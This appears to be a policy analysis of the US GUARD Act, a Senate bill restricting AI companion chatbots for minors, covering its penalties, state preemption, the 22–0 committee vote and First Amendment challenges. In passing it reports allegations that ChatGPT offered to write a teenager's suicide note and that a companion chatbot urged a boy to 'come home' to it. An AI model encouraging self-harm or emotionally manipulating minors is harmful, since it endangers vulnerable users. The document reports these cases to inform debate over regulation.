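Two cases from the September hearing show how much these words could matter. Matthew Raine said he would not want a chatbot to talk to a 20-year-old the way ChatGPT had talked to his son Adam, but the amended offense would not cover a chatbot that induced a 20-year-old to suicide. Raine also alleges that ChatGPT offered to write Adam's suicide note. That would be easier to call encouraging suicide than inducing it, so prosecutors could have had a simpler case under the introduced text. Garcia's account, in which a chatbot urged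 her son to "come home" to it, is closer to inducement, though a defendant would dispute what the words meant. The bill would not apply to either death, since both happened before any version existed.

Neither offense now covers designing or developing a chatbot. Under the amended text, an engineer who builds a dangerous prototype commits no crime if nobody releases it, but a company that releases it commits a crime if it acts with the required knowledge or recklessness.

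### Who could enforce the bill, and how large could the penalties be?

Besides prosecuting the two crimes, the U.S. Attorney General could sue companies that violate the ban or the requirements for accounts, age checks and disclosures. A court could order a company to comply, award restitution or impose a civil penalty of up to $250,000 for each violation. The Attorney General would not have to prove that the company knew it was breaking the rules, so for most companies civil penalties would be a more immediate risk than prosecution.

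The bill contains no method for counting violations. Its only guidance is that each violation "shall be considered a separate violation", which is circular. If a companion company failed to check 1,000 users, a court might count one violation for each user. The maximum civil penalty would then be:

- introduced text: 1,000 × $100,000 = $100 million;
- amended text: 1,000 × $250,000 = $250 million.

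But a court could also treat the missing age check as a single failure, with a maximum penalty of $250,000, or count every conversation those users had, which would push the maximum far above $250 million. Judges could impose much less, but a small developer deciding whether to offer a borderline product wouldn't know which maximum applied.

State attorneys general could also sue, but only for an injunction, a court order to stop the violation. EFF describes the $250,000 fines as "enforced by both federal and state officials," which is wrong because states could not seek the fines. The introduced text allowed state suits over any violation of the act, but the committee limited them to violations of the ban and the requirements for accounts, age checks and disclosures. Neither text gives parents or other users a right to sue.

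The amended text would reduce the Attorney General's power in two other ways. First, the committee deleted the power to issue subpoenas and compel testimony while investigating possible violations. Federal lawyers would still have the ordinary tools of criminal investigations and of lawsuits already under way, but the bill would no longer give them a special way to demand a company's records before suing. Second, the committee barred the Attorney General from writing regulations that impose requirements the act does not expressly authorize, or that govern the development, deployment or general operation of AI beyond the act's own subjects. So the Attorney General could probably explain what counts as a reasonable age check but could not, for instance, order companies to test their models for safety before release.

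The new severability clause keeps the rest of the act in force if a court strikes down one part. This matters because the age checks are likely to face a First Amendment challenge. If a court struck down only the age checks, the disclosure rules and the two crimes could remain. The ban on minors' use would remain law but have little effect, since it depends on the result of an age check.

### Would states keep their own chatbot laws?

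The bill would leave in force any state law that protects chatbot users at least as well as the bill does. Tech Oversight summarizes this as allowing states to enact their own protections. ITIF, which would prefer one national rule, criticizes the amended text for not preempting state law, but the clause has the same wording in the introduced text.

Stricter state laws could still give state attorneys general powers that the GUARD Act would not. Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reports that New York legislators passed a bill in June 2026, S 9051, that prohibits companies from offering companion chatbots to minors and lets the state's attorney general seek fines of up to $25,000 per violation. That maximum is a tenth of the GUARD Act's, but under the GUARD Act the state's attorney general could ask a court only for an injunction.

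Weaker or different state laws are harder to classify. Washington State's HB 2225, passed in March 2026, requires companion chatbots to tell minors that they are not human, according to K-12 Dive. Companies must also take reasonable measures to prevent sexual content and prolonged emotional relationships with minors. The law does not bar minors from using companions, so in that respect it is less protective than the GUARD Act. But the federal bill has no direct equivalent to Washington's requirement on prolonged emotional relationships. Courts would have to decide whether to compare the two laws as a whole or one provision at a time.

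The answer might not matter much for Washington in practice. The GUARD Act has no clause that expressly overrides weaker state laws, and under the ordinary rules of preemption, federal law usually overrides a state law only if the two conflict. A company could obey both laws by excluding minors and meeting any remaining state duties. The laws would conflict if, for example, a state barred companies from asking adults for identity documents and accepted no other proof of age. Such a law might protect users' privacy more than the GUARD Act but protect minors less, and the bill has no rule for weighing the two.

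### Three cases

Both texts exclude a shop's service bot if it gives only limited replies about orders and cannot discuss anything else. The shop would then have no duties under the bill, even if a 16-year-old asks the bot about a late delivery. But many newer service bots use general language models and can answer unrelated questions, so they would probably count as AI chatbots.

Under the introduced text, a teenager would have needed an account and an age check to ask a shop's chatbot about a parcel. After the check, the shop could have let the teenager continue unless the bot was also a companion. Before the committee vote, EFF's *Tell Congress* warned that the bill could cover customer-service tools, and the introduced text supports that warning. Under the amended text, the shop would have to require an account and an age check only if its bot was a companion. It would still have to give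 the required notices, including one saying that the bot does not offer medical or legal services.

EFF argues that even the amended definition might cover the bot if it responds sympathetically to an upset customer. If the teenager writes that the parcel was a present for a dying grandmother and the bot expresses sorrow, the teenager has made an emotional disclosure, and the two have arguably had an emotional interaction. But the exchange lasts a few minutes and ends when the parcel turns up, so a court that read "sustained" as applying to emotional interactions would exclude the bot. That seems the better reading, since the bill's findings are about companions that manipulate children, not polite customer service. Giving the bot a name would not change this by itself. The bot would also have to present itself as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity, and simulate the required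 relationship or emotional interaction.

A general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT is an AI chatbot under both the introduced and committee versions of the bill. The introduced version would have required every user to have an account and undergo an age check. A 16-year-old could then have kept using the assistant, unless its design made it a companion. Medill News Service reported that the bill distinguishes companions from chatbots like ChatGPT, but neither version names any product or exempts general-purpose assistants.

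Under the amended text, the outcome depends on whether the assistant counts as a companion. If it does, the company must verify that every user is an adult and exclude the 16-year-old completely, even from homework help. If it doesn't, the 16-year-old can use it without an age check, and the company only has to provide the notices and avoid the two crimes.

Which result applies depends on both how the assistant works and how people use it. A teenager who asks only about algebra has no emotional interaction with it. But Adam Raine also started with homework, and his father says he went on to confide in ChatGPT for months. Those conversations could fit the amended definition well because they were sustained and included emotional disclosures from the user. The bill classifies chatbots rather than individual conversations, and it has no rule for a product that acts as a companion for some users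 and a homework tool for others. Under one reading, the whole assistant becomes a companion once it regularly has conversations like his. Another reading looks at the assistant's typical use. A company might try to avoid the definition by having the assistant decline emotional conversations with anyone who has not proved their age, but nothing in the bill confirms that this would work.

At the markup, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, spoke as if the ban applied to all chatbots. The Miami Herald reported that critics think the bill's definition of a companion may allow that reading. Duball reports in *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate* that Hawley told the committee the bill does not ban chatbots altogether. The text supports Hawley on chatbots in general, since it has separate rules for chatbots and companions, but it leaves unclear whether the ban covers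 the large assistants that teenagers use most.

**A 16-year-old opens a role-play app and chats with a fictional character.** An app like Character.AI, where a user can have a continuing romance or friendship with a character, would almost certainly count as a companion under both versions of the bill, because its purpose is to simulate personal interaction and its characters persist and present themselves as fictional. The company would have to exclude the 16-year-old and check the age of every adult user. Character.AI has already said it would stop open-ended chats for under-18s, so the bill would mainly make that policy a legal duty and set a standard for the company's age checks.

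It is less clear whether the amended definition covers apps that use a character for another purpose, such as a game or lessons. The definition requires both a persona and a simulated relationship or emotional interaction with the user. The narrator of a text adventure may speak for a dozen characters without forming any relationship with the player, so the game probably isn't covered. A history tutor that speaks as Abraham Lincoln for a whole school year could be covered if it remembers the pupil, offers encouragement and asks how the week has been.

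Neither text of the bill exempts education, unlike the Washington law and a similar one in Oregon. Hawley nonetheless said at the markup that the GUARD Act would not affect schools that use chatbots for education, and the San Mateo Daily Journal reported that it would allow limited educational uses. Amelia Vance, president of the Public Interest Privacy Center, told K-12 Dive that tutoring tools with a persona could be a "gray area" for bills of this kind. A tutoring tool that a school licenses might fall outside the bill because it is not publicly available to consumers, but that argument would not apply if a parent downloaded the same tool from an app store.

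### When would the rules take effect?

Both texts would take effect 180 days after enactment. If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, the rules would apply from 29 June 2027. The bill gives small companies no extra time and includes no trial period. It also sets no deadline for the Attorney General to issue regulations on age checks, and AI companion companies would have to freeze their existing accounts on the day the rules took effect even if those regulations had not been issued.

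## How did the bill win a unanimous committee vote?

The Judiciary Committee took no formal action on S. 3062 for six months after Hawley introduced it. During those months he signed up senators from both parties, including more members of the committee. He then brought the committee a narrower text that addressed the broadest complaint about the bill. On 30 April 2026, with several of the parents watching, the committee adopted his text without a recorded vote and approved the bill 22–0. At least two of the senators who voted yes said they wanted more changes.

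### How the bill gained nineteen cosponsors

Britt was the only Republican among the five senators who cosponsored the bill on its first day (four by Senator Josh Hawley's count, which leaves out Kelly). Three more Republicans, Mike Lee of Utah, James Lankford of Oklahoma and Tom Cotton of Arkansas, joined within two days of each other in November. The bill had eleven cosponsors, seven Democrats and four Republicans, by 10 December, when Hawley's office announced the new names.

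Among the newcomers, Cotton emphasized keeping sexually explicit material away from minors, while Lee emphasized holding technology companies accountable for lying to children. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, said that nearly three-quarters of young people were turning to unregulated chatbots, apparently another imprecise reference to the Common Sense Media survey.

Bill Sponsor gives the date on which each senator signed on:

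| Date | Senators who joined | Total | Judiciary Committee members in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Blumenthal (D), Britt (R), Warner (D), Murphy (D), Kelly (D) | 5 | 2 |
| 29 October | Gallego (D) | 6 | 2 |
| 19–20 November | Lee (R), Lankford (R), Cotton (R) | 9 | 3 |
| 1–2 December | Welch (D), Hassan (D) | 11 | 4 |
| 12–29 January 2026 | Cortez Masto (D), Kaine (D) | 13 | 4 |
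| 5 March | Gillibrand (D), Ricketts (R) | 15 | 4 |
| 11–17 March | Blackburn (R), Whitehouse (D) | 17 | 6 |
| 17 April | Durbin (D) | 18 | 7 |
| 11 May | Coons (D) | 19 | 8 |

The bill's final list of cosponsors has thirteen Democrats and six Republicans. Eight of them sit on the Judiciary Committee, which with Hawley makes nine of its 22 members, three short of a majority. The last four senators to join were all committee members. Durbin's support probably mattered most, because he is the committee's senior Democrat and had favored a different approach in September, making AI companies liable for harm. Grassley, the committee's chair, never became a cosponsor.

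The table also shows why published counts of cosponsors differ. The bill had seventeen from 17 March to 17 April and eighteen once Durbin joined, which was the number Roll Call gave on the day of the vote. The official record of the markup, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Results of Executive Business Meeting* (2026), lists Coons, the nineteenth, as added by unanimous consent that same day, but his cosponsorship formally took effect on 11 May, when Grassley reported the bill.

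Two other claims about cosponsors are wrong or misleading. Mitchell (2026), in *Hawley's AI Chatbot Bill Expected to Pass Committee*, an article in the conservative Daily Signal, reported three Democratic cosponsors the day before the markup, when there were twelve. Three of the four cosponsors whom Hawley's office calls original are Democrats. In *Cornyn Backs AI Guardrails to Prevent Child Abuse* (Office of Senator John Cornyn, 2026), the Texas Republican says he is glad to be "a cosponsor of this bill", but the release covers both the GUARD Act and TREY's Law, a bill against confidentiality agreements that hide child sexual abuse. He cosponsored TREY's Law but not the GUARD Act.

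### Did the committee postpone the vote?

Congress Docket's *Business meeting to consider S.1572* (2026) lists the GUARD Act on the committee's agenda for 23 April, along with two other bills and five nominees. The committee voted on the Act a week later, on 30 April.

The delay was probably routine. The committee's Rule I.3 lets any member have an item held over for a week or until the next meeting, whichever is later, and the committee often does this with items on the agenda for the first time. Grassley planned votes on 30 April for all the bills and nominees from the 23 April agenda, and said that most of the newer items would wait (*Prepared Opening Statement by Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa*, 2026). One of those newer items, the nomination of Justin Smith to a federal appeals court, received a vote on 14 May (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Time Change Notice of Committee Executive Business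 Meeting*, 2026). Hawley may have used the extra week to finish his new text, but no known account links the delay to negotiations or opposition.

### The lobbying

Parents and technology groups pressed the committee in the last days of April. Matthew and Maria Raine, Megan Garcia and another mother, Mandi Furniss, wrote to the leaders of the Senate Judiciary and Commerce committees, according to Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026). The Tech Oversight Project (2026) reported that more than 400 parents signed the letter.

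The parents included the Commerce Committee because its chair, Ted Cruz, who also sits on Judiciary, had just introduced a rival bill with Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat. That bill, the CHATBOT Act, relied on parental controls instead of a ban. The parents did not name it, but they contrasted the GUARD Act with proposals offering "the bare minimum safeguards Big Tech is willing to support" and with proposals that left most of the work to families.

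More than 60 organizations also backed the GUARD Act by the day of the markup, according to The Tech Oversight Project, which endorsed the bill that morning. In December, Hawley's office had named supporters including RAINN, which helps survivors of sexual violence; the National Parents Union; and the Family Research Council, a conservative Christian organization. Support from such different groups made it easier for senators of either party to vote yes.

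Hawley told Fox News after the vote that the bill had overcome a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry." The Fox News article does not name the companies he meant or describe what they did. Public evidence confirms that trade groups opposed the bill, but it can't show how hard individual companies lobbied senators in private.

The clearest opposition came from NetChoice (2026), a trade association for internet companies. In a letter to the committee on 23 April, it called the bill unconstitutional and a danger to users' privacy, and warned that the age checks would spread to ordinary businesses. A restaurant chain or airline that added an AI chat feature to its website, for example, might have to check every visitor's age. On the morning of the markup, NetChoice's *Senate Judiciary Should Oppose Digital ID Mandate for Chatbots* urged senators to reject the bill and called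 instead for a national data-privacy law, full funding and enforcement of existing laws that help police catch online predators, and the group's own policy package, the "Digital Safety Shield". Chamber of Progress, another technology industry group, also opposed the bill. One of its policy directors, Aden Hizkias, told Medill News Service (2026) that a generation without access to these tools would miss out on learning to use them.

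OpenAI publicly supported the Cruz–Schatz bill, saying it included many provisions that the company had proposed with Common Sense Media for a California law, as Mitchell reported. Common Sense Media's own witness at the September hearing had wanted minors kept off AI companions, which the Cruz–Schatz bill would not do. OpenAI's statement did not criticize the GUARD Act, but the company had given senators who disliked Hawley's bill an alternative to support. Roll Call described the technology industry as opposed to both bills, which is too sweeping given OpenAI's support for one of them.

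Spending reports don't show how large the campaign was. Legis1 (2026), a service that tracks Congress, reported that in the first quarter of 2026 Anthropic spent $50,000 lobbying on AI safety issues, Pinterest spent $70,000 on subjects including age verification, and the cable industry's association, NCTA, spent $80,000 on subjects including children's online safety. These sums cover whole policy areas, not just the GUARD Act, and don't show which side of the bill, if any, the spenders took. They also stop at the end of March, before any last-minute campaign in late April.

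### Who negotiated the amended text, and why?

The U.S. Senate draft of the new text lists Hawley as the senator proposing it. The committee's record lists it as a managers' amendment, which is a package that the senators in charge of a bill put forward, usually after talks with colleagues. Neither the record nor the press coverage names anyone who took part in such talks. Blumenthal, as the lead Democratic sponsor, very likely did, and Durbin may have, but this is a guess based on their positions.

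The EFF says that lawmakers narrowed the bill "following criticism", and the timing is consistent with that. On Monday of that week, the EFF warned that companies facing large fines would block minors from useful tools, a warning The Record quoted in its report on the markup. NetChoice had made its point about restaurants and airlines four days earlier. The narrower amendment removed much of the basis for both complaints. But drafting a substitute takes time, so Hawley may have decided on the change well before either group published its latest criticism.

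The age checks and the ban on companions for minors stayed in the bill and the maximum fines rose, so the industry did not get most of what it wanted. He appears to have conceded what was hardest to defend and kept the parts he cared about most. According to Duball, he called the bill "very modest" at the markup and said that he and his cosponsors "could've gone a lot broader", as he had at times thought they should.

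The committee released the new wording only after the meeting, so critics had no chance to respond to it before the vote. NetChoice was still attacking a bill that morning that would require identity checks for every chatbot user.

### The markup on 30 April

The committee met at 10:15 a.m. in the Hart Senate Office Building, with fourteen nominations and six bills on its agenda. Grassley opened by recognizing the families in the room and said that Character.AI had manipulated their children, but the son of one parent there, Maria Raine, had used ChatGPT. Garcia was also present, and Axios had reported that Matthew Raine and Furniss would attend. Blumenthal thanked Raine, Garcia and Furniss by name as the parents who had come forward at the September hearing.

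The parents probably did not speak at the markup. Fox News reported that Garcia and others testified to the committee on Thursday, but a markup normally has no witnesses. Medill reported that Hawley shared accounts from the families, and *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from the Office of Senator Josh Hawley, says only that parents "watched" as the committee approved the bill. Their presence may still have affected the tone of the debate, since several senators addressed them directly and anyone opposing the bill would have had to vote against it in front of them.

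Hawley presented the bill as common sense. According to *U.S. Senator Katie Britt Priorities Advanced out of Senate Judiciary Committee* (Office of Senator Katie Britt, 2026), he said it began after an earlier hearing, when Britt asked him why senators could never do anything to protect children. Britt argued that companies whose machines can solve very complex problems could also stop those machines from encouraging suicide, and called it "sick" that senators had to make them do it. Cornyn said the bill built on work by Texas and other states, and entered into the record two letters on AI and child safety from Texas state senator Angela Paxton.

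Senator Richard Blumenthal warned that after the vote, companies would send "armies of lawyers and lobbyists" against the bill, whatever they said in public, according to the transcript in his office's *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots*. He expected them to talk about the First Amendment and free enterprise. He also asked his colleagues to approach senators outside the committee who had not met the parents.

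Three Democratic senators, Amy Klobuchar, Cory Booker and Sheldon Whitehouse, wanted Congress to go further. They used the debate to call for repealing Section 230, the part of a 1996 law that protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. The GUARD Act would not repeal it, but none of the three made repeal a condition of supporting the bill.

Two other senators were less comfortable with the bill itself. Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, said he had "questions and concerns" about the privacy and security of the age checks, and wanted to keep working on that part. Cruz called for revisions immediately after voting yes. He thought chatbots could benefit children, citing the Alpha School in Texas, which uses AI in teaching. He seems to have objected partly because he read the ban as covering all chatbots, but he also had his own bill to promote.

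The committee's record lists no amendment from either of them. The only one listed is Hawley's, which the committee adopted by unanimous consent. Senators therefore never voted separately on the most disputed parts, such as the age checks or the decision to exclude 17-year-olds along with younger children. The roll call shows that everyone preferred the whole package to no bill, or was at least willing to let it move forward.

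All twelve Republicans and all ten Democrats voted yes. Six of them voted by proxy: Republicans Thom Tillis and Eric Schmitt, and Democrats Coons, Mazie Hirono, Padilla and Welch. The sixteen votes cast in person were enough to approve the bill. It was the only unanimous vote among the eight roll-call votes the committee took that day. A carjacking bill passed 18–4, and three nominees advanced 12–10 on party lines.

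The committee approved the bill on Thursday, 30 April, according to its own record and Hawley's office. Medill's report incorrectly gives the day as Wednesday, as does The Fulcrum's republished version, *Senate Committee advances bill banning AI companions for children* (2026), although its photo caption has the right date. Medill also says the House companion bill was filed on Wednesday, but it was filed on Thursday.

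### What does 22–0 mean for the full Senate?

The committee vote is good evidence that the bill has support well beyond its sponsors. Thirteen of the 22 yes votes came from senators who had not cosponsored it, ranging from conservative Republicans to liberal Democrats. Another eleven senators cosponsored the bill but don't sit on the committee. In total, 33 senators, fifteen Republicans and eighteen Democrats, have voted for the bill or cosponsored it, 27 fewer than the 60 normally needed to end debate. Many of the remaining 67 may well support it, but the committee vote doesn't show how many.

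The committee vote does not bind the senators who cast it. Senators may vote to report a bill because they want it passed or because they want the full Senate to work on it, and Padilla's remarks sound closer to the second. Cruz or Padilla could still vote against the bill on the floor, or object if Hawley tried to pass it by unanimous consent. Neither is known to have threatened to do so at the markup.

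A senator can also vote for one chatbot bill and then work on another. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, voted for the GUARD Act in April. In June he became the lead cosponsor of the SAFE KIDS Act, a separate bill from John Curtis, a Utah Republican, on chatbot safety and parental controls, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). Senators who agree that Congress should act may still disagree about which bill to pass, though Schiff's work on the second bill doesn't necessarily mean he turned against Hawley's.

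TREY's Law, Cruz's bill on confidentiality agreements, is an example of how loosely committee votes and floor action can be linked. Grassley had planned a committee vote on the bill for 30 April, but the committee postponed it. Congress Docket now lists the bill as "held at the desk", which for a Senate bill usually means that the Senate has passed it and the House has received it. The same page still lists the GUARD Act on the Senate calendar.

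## What are the main objections, and does the amended text meet them?

The amended text largely meets the objection that the bill would require age checks for every chatbot, and it reduces the privacy risk but doesn't remove it. It does nothing for parents who want their teenager to use an AI companion. It may also have made the age checks harder to defend in court, because they now apply only to chatbots that talk in a certain way. The free-speech objection matters most, because a court that accepted it could stop parts of the law from taking effect.

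| Objection | Main critics | Effect of the committee's changes |
|---|---|---|
| The bill covers ordinary chatbots | EFF, NetChoice | Mostly met, but unclear for large general assistants |
| Identity data could leak | EFF, NetChoice | Partly met |
| Parents get no choice | EFF, ITIF, NetChoice | Not met |
| Minors lose helpful tools | EFF, ITIF | Mostly met for homework and search, not for companions |
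| States could still set their own rules | ITIF | No change |
| The bill violates the First Amendment | EFF, ITIF, NetChoice | Helps the two criminal offenses, but the ban remains vulnerable |

Much of the published criticism concerns the bill as introduced. NetChoice wrote its letter a week before the markup, and several free-market groups also published before the committee released the amended text. EFF has criticized both versions, and ITIF has criticized the amended one. After the vote, Nazzaro, reporting for The Hill, quoted an objection to ID checks for "any American who wishes to interact with an AI chatbot", a requirement that the amended text drops.

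### Ordinary chatbots

EFF's *The GUARD Act Isn’t Targeting Dangerous AI* (2026), published before the markup, describes a teenager trying to fix a problem with an order. The shop would have to add a full age-verification system to its chatbot or block minors, and EFF expected many companies to block them. This argument doesn't depend on how a court would read the bill, because fear of the fines could be enough to make companies exclude minors.

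According to Roll Call, Hawley replied at the markup that the bill is a "targeted, tailored effort". That description fits the amended text much better than the introduced one, and EFF accepts that the narrower scope deals with some of the broadest concerns.

The problem remains for general assistants that people sometimes confide in. The company behind one could check every user's age, exclude minors, or make the assistant less warm so that it no longer resembles a companion. EFF predicts that some smaller developers would disable conversational features, and the higher fines make that more likely. Some parents might welcome a colder assistant. But a company might also program it to end the conversation when a distressed 15-year-old starts to confide, which is when a careful reply and a crisis line number could help most.

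### Privacy and identity data

Critics of the age checks point to recent security failures. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, reports that an October 2025 breach at 5CA, which checked ages for the chat platform Discord, exposed the IDs of 70,000 users. Cato and NetChoice also cite the European Union's age-verification app, released in April 2026, which security experts reportedly broke into in two minutes. On the day of the markup, NetChoice cited a warning about identity checks from more than 430 privacy and security experts.

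EFF also worries about people who would fail or avoid the check. Millions of Americans have no current government ID or no account at a major bank. In its critique of the introduced text, EFF said abuse survivors, undocumented people and political dissidents are among those who avoid systems that require identification. It also complained that the bill gave users no way to appeal a wrong age estimate, and the amended text doesn't add one.

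The sponsors respond by pointing to the bill's limits on collecting, keeping and sharing age data. The committee's changes also help, because far fewer people would need an age check and some of them could pass it without showing the companion company an ID. Padilla still had doubts about this part of the bill when he voted for it.

NetChoice overstates the danger when it says that platforms would store age data long-term and government officials would sift through it. Both versions of the bill limit how long companies may keep the data, and neither gives the government routine access to it. But the limit is loose, because a company may keep what it reasonably needs to "maintain compliance", which could include proof of old checks.

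The bill's data rules also cover only age-verification data, not the conversations, in which an adult may have told an AI companion things nobody else knows. A leak that connected those conversations to verified names could do more harm than a leak of the IDs alone.

### Parents' choice

EFF gives two examples of families who might want an AI companion. In one, an isolated teenager uses it to practice social interaction. In the other, a parent deployed in the military sets up an AI storyteller for a young child. ITIF objects that a single rule for all minors ignores the difference between a 13-year-old and a 16-year-old, or between two 16-year-olds. NetChoice says the government would be taking over a decision that belongs to parents.

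Many of the bill's supporters are parents too. Jane Doe told the senators that her family had used parental controls, and Matthew Raine had thought of ChatGPT as a study tool. Under a consent rule, they would have had to decide whether to approve a product whose risks they couldn't see. More than 400 parents wrote to the committee and also objected to leaving most of the work to families. Representative Blake Moore, a Utah Republican who sponsors the House bill, said that children's development should be grounded in "real-world interactions", according to PYMNTS. The law already overrides parents on some products, such as cigarettes, which a shop may not sell to a 14-year-old even if the child's mother approves.

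The committee did not add a parental consent option. Parents could still pass the age check themselves and hand over the phone, since the bill penalizes only companies. But the app would then treat the child as an adult and might turn off any protections it has for younger users. So the bill would push families who had thought carefully about using a companion toward the version least suited to a child.

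The Cruz–Schatz bill is a softer alternative that would require family accounts for children under 13 and make them optional for teenagers. Parents could use them to limit time, change privacy settings and read conversations, according to Roll Call. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report for ITIF, proposes another, a "child flag" that parents would set once on each device. Apps with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block users whose devices have it. Adults would not need to prove their age, but the flag would protect only children whose parents turn it on.

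### Helpful uses

ITIF argues that companions can act as tutors, coaches and even therapists, and that some young people find it easier to practice social skills with them than with other people. *The GUARD Act Undermines the First Amendment and Parental Choice*, published by the free-market think tank R Street, cites a Pew poll in which most American teenagers used chatbots and more of them reported a positive effect on their lives than a negative one. But the poll covers chatbots in general, while the bill bans minors only from companions.

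ITIF also says that most young people treat companions as tools and don't confuse them with friends, but it gives no figures. About a third of the teenagers in the Common Sense Media survey use companions socially, and the bill's supporters worry that this time might displace human friendships. Neither side has good evidence about long-term effects. Coons argued for acting soon because AI is developing so quickly that Congress has "even less time" to control it, PYMNTS reported.

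Under the amended text, minors would keep ordinary homework help but lose role-play, emotional support and perhaps tutors with a lasting personality. The bill makes no exception for a companion that clinicians have tested or that a therapist supervises. Congress could fix this gap more easily than most of the others, because it could exempt such products without opening general companion apps to minors.

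NetChoice also called the introduced bill a ban on speech about legal, medical, financial and psychological advice. Neither version bans such speech. A chatbot could still explain a tax rule or a symptom, but it would have to tell users that it doesn't provide professional services.

### Different rules in different states

Ambrose counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbots by August 2026 and warned that a patchwork of rules would be hard for companies to follow. ITIF made the same complaint about the GUARD Act, and the committee did not change the clause on state laws.

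The Tech Oversight Project counts the states' freedom to protect their residents among the bill's benefits. That freedom could also partly make up for weak federal enforcement, because only the U.S. Attorney General could seek the bill's civil penalties. The group overstates the states' powers when it says that state attorneys general could bring criminal cases under the bill, which lets them sue only for an injunction.

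The patchwork of state laws would matter little for minors' access to AI companions, because no state could require more than a complete ban. But companies would still have to follow different state rules on notices, crisis referrals and protections for adults.

### How would a court test the bill?

The First Amendment bars Congress from abridging the freedom of speech, but courts judge some restrictions more harshly than others. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025) describes three tests:

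- **Strict scrutiny** applies to laws that target speech because of its content. The government must show that the law is the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling interest. The Court says this test is almost always fatal to a law.
- **Intermediate scrutiny** applies to laws that burden speech regardless of content, or only as a side effect. Such a law must advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary.
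- **Rational-basis review** applies to laws that restrict only unprotected speech, such as obscenity. Almost any plausible reason is enough.

The bill's opponents rely most on *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down, 7–2, California's ban on selling or renting violent video games to minors. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that minors have First Amendment rights and that a state can't create a new category of unprotected speech just for children. Applying strict scrutiny, the Court found that California's studies did not prove that the games caused harm, and that the industry's rating system already helped parents. It also rejected the argument that games deserved less protection because they were interactive.

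Supporters can point to the *Paxton* decision, in which the Court voted 6–3 to uphold a Texas law requiring age checks on websites where more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors. Minors have no right to see material that is obscene for them, so Texas could keep it from them and check ages to do so. Adults do have a right to see it, but the Court treated the burden on their speech as a side effect of the age check and applied intermediate scrutiny.

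NetChoice calls *Paxton* a narrow ruling about pornography. Thayer (2026) reads it more broadly in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, published by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump. Thayer argues that if the government may restrict a product offline, it may check ages for the online version. Even on that reading, the government would need an existing power to keep AI companions from minors. Thayer suggests using its power to protect children from unfair or deceptive business practices, but this stretches the decision well beyond sexual material.

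A court would also have to decide whether a chatbot's output is speech. In Megan Garcia's case, Judge Anne Conway said in 2025 that she was "not prepared", at that early stage, to hold that it was. But she agreed that the company could assert its users' right to receive that output, according to *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*, a summary by the law firm Akin. The case settled without a definitive answer, as Lyons (2026) noted in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*.

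*AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026), a paper for the technology policy group TechFreedom, argues that the right to receive information is enough to protect chatbot output, whoever or whatever produced the words. It also compares a company's choices about training and guardrails to a newspaper's editorial decisions. EFF adds that a chatbot's output partly reflects what the user has asked it to write. A commentator quoted by Medill sided with the government, saying that AI companies had a more "diluted" speech interest than social media companies. Courts seem more likely than not to recognize some protection, if only because users have rights of their own. If they recognized none, most of the constitutional case against the bill would fail.

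### The companion ban

Of the bill's main parts, the ban is the most likely to be struck down under current law. The bill defines a companion chatbot partly by what it expresses, such as affection or a lasting persona. NetChoice, ITIF and Barthold all consider such rules content-based, which would subject them to strict scrutiny. The government could answer that the bill regulates how a product works, since the ban applies whether a companion discusses football or politics. A judge who accepted that might apply intermediate scrutiny, but the government would still have to explain why the ban must cover everyone under 18.

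Under strict scrutiny, the government's first difficulty would be proving harm. The Cato Institute says the AI harms that the bill presumes are "not sufficiently proven", and no court in the lawsuits is yet known to have ruled that a chatbot caused a death. Still, the government would have some evidence of a kind that California lacked, including chat logs from children who died and Meta's own rules allowing "sensual" conversations with minors. This is evidence that companies let dangerous conversations happen, but not that companions are harmful to minors in general, which is closer to what a total ban assumes.

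The alternatives could be a bigger problem. Opponents could cite the Cruz–Schatz bill, the child flag and Washington State's law, which tries to curb harmful companion behavior without excluding minors. The government would have to prove that such measures wouldn't work well enough. Doe's experience with parental controls would help the government, but one family's experience is unlikely to be enough.

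Supporters may hope that the Supreme Court has become more willing to restrict what minors can see. Thayer quotes Justice Clarence Thomas's dissent in *Brown*, in which Thomas argued that the founding generation recognized no right to speak to children without going through their parents. A dissent isn't law, and Thomas's argument is also a poor fit for the GUARD Act, because the bill excludes children even when their parents agree.

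### The age checks

The legal case for the age checks depends largely on the ban. If Congress may keep minors away from AI companions, *Paxton* suggests that it may also require proof of age, and the Court has called government ID and transaction data legitimate ways to provide it. If Congress may not impose the ban, the checks would have little left to enforce and would still burden adults.

To defend adults' anonymity, Barthold cites *Lamont v. Postmaster General*, a 1965 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a rule that people had to return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Having to identify yourself can put you off reading something you have a right to read. Thayer replies that anonymity protects people from retaliation or shame in front of others, and that a chatbot can't judge them. He overlooks the company that stores the conversation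 and anyone who might steal it.

Thayer advises legislators to cover all chatbots, because a court would then probably see the rule as content-neutral and apply intermediate scrutiny. The introduced text required age checks for all chatbots. The committee's amended text requires them only for companion chatbots, which burdens far fewer people but gives opponents a better argument that the rule depends on the content of the conversation.

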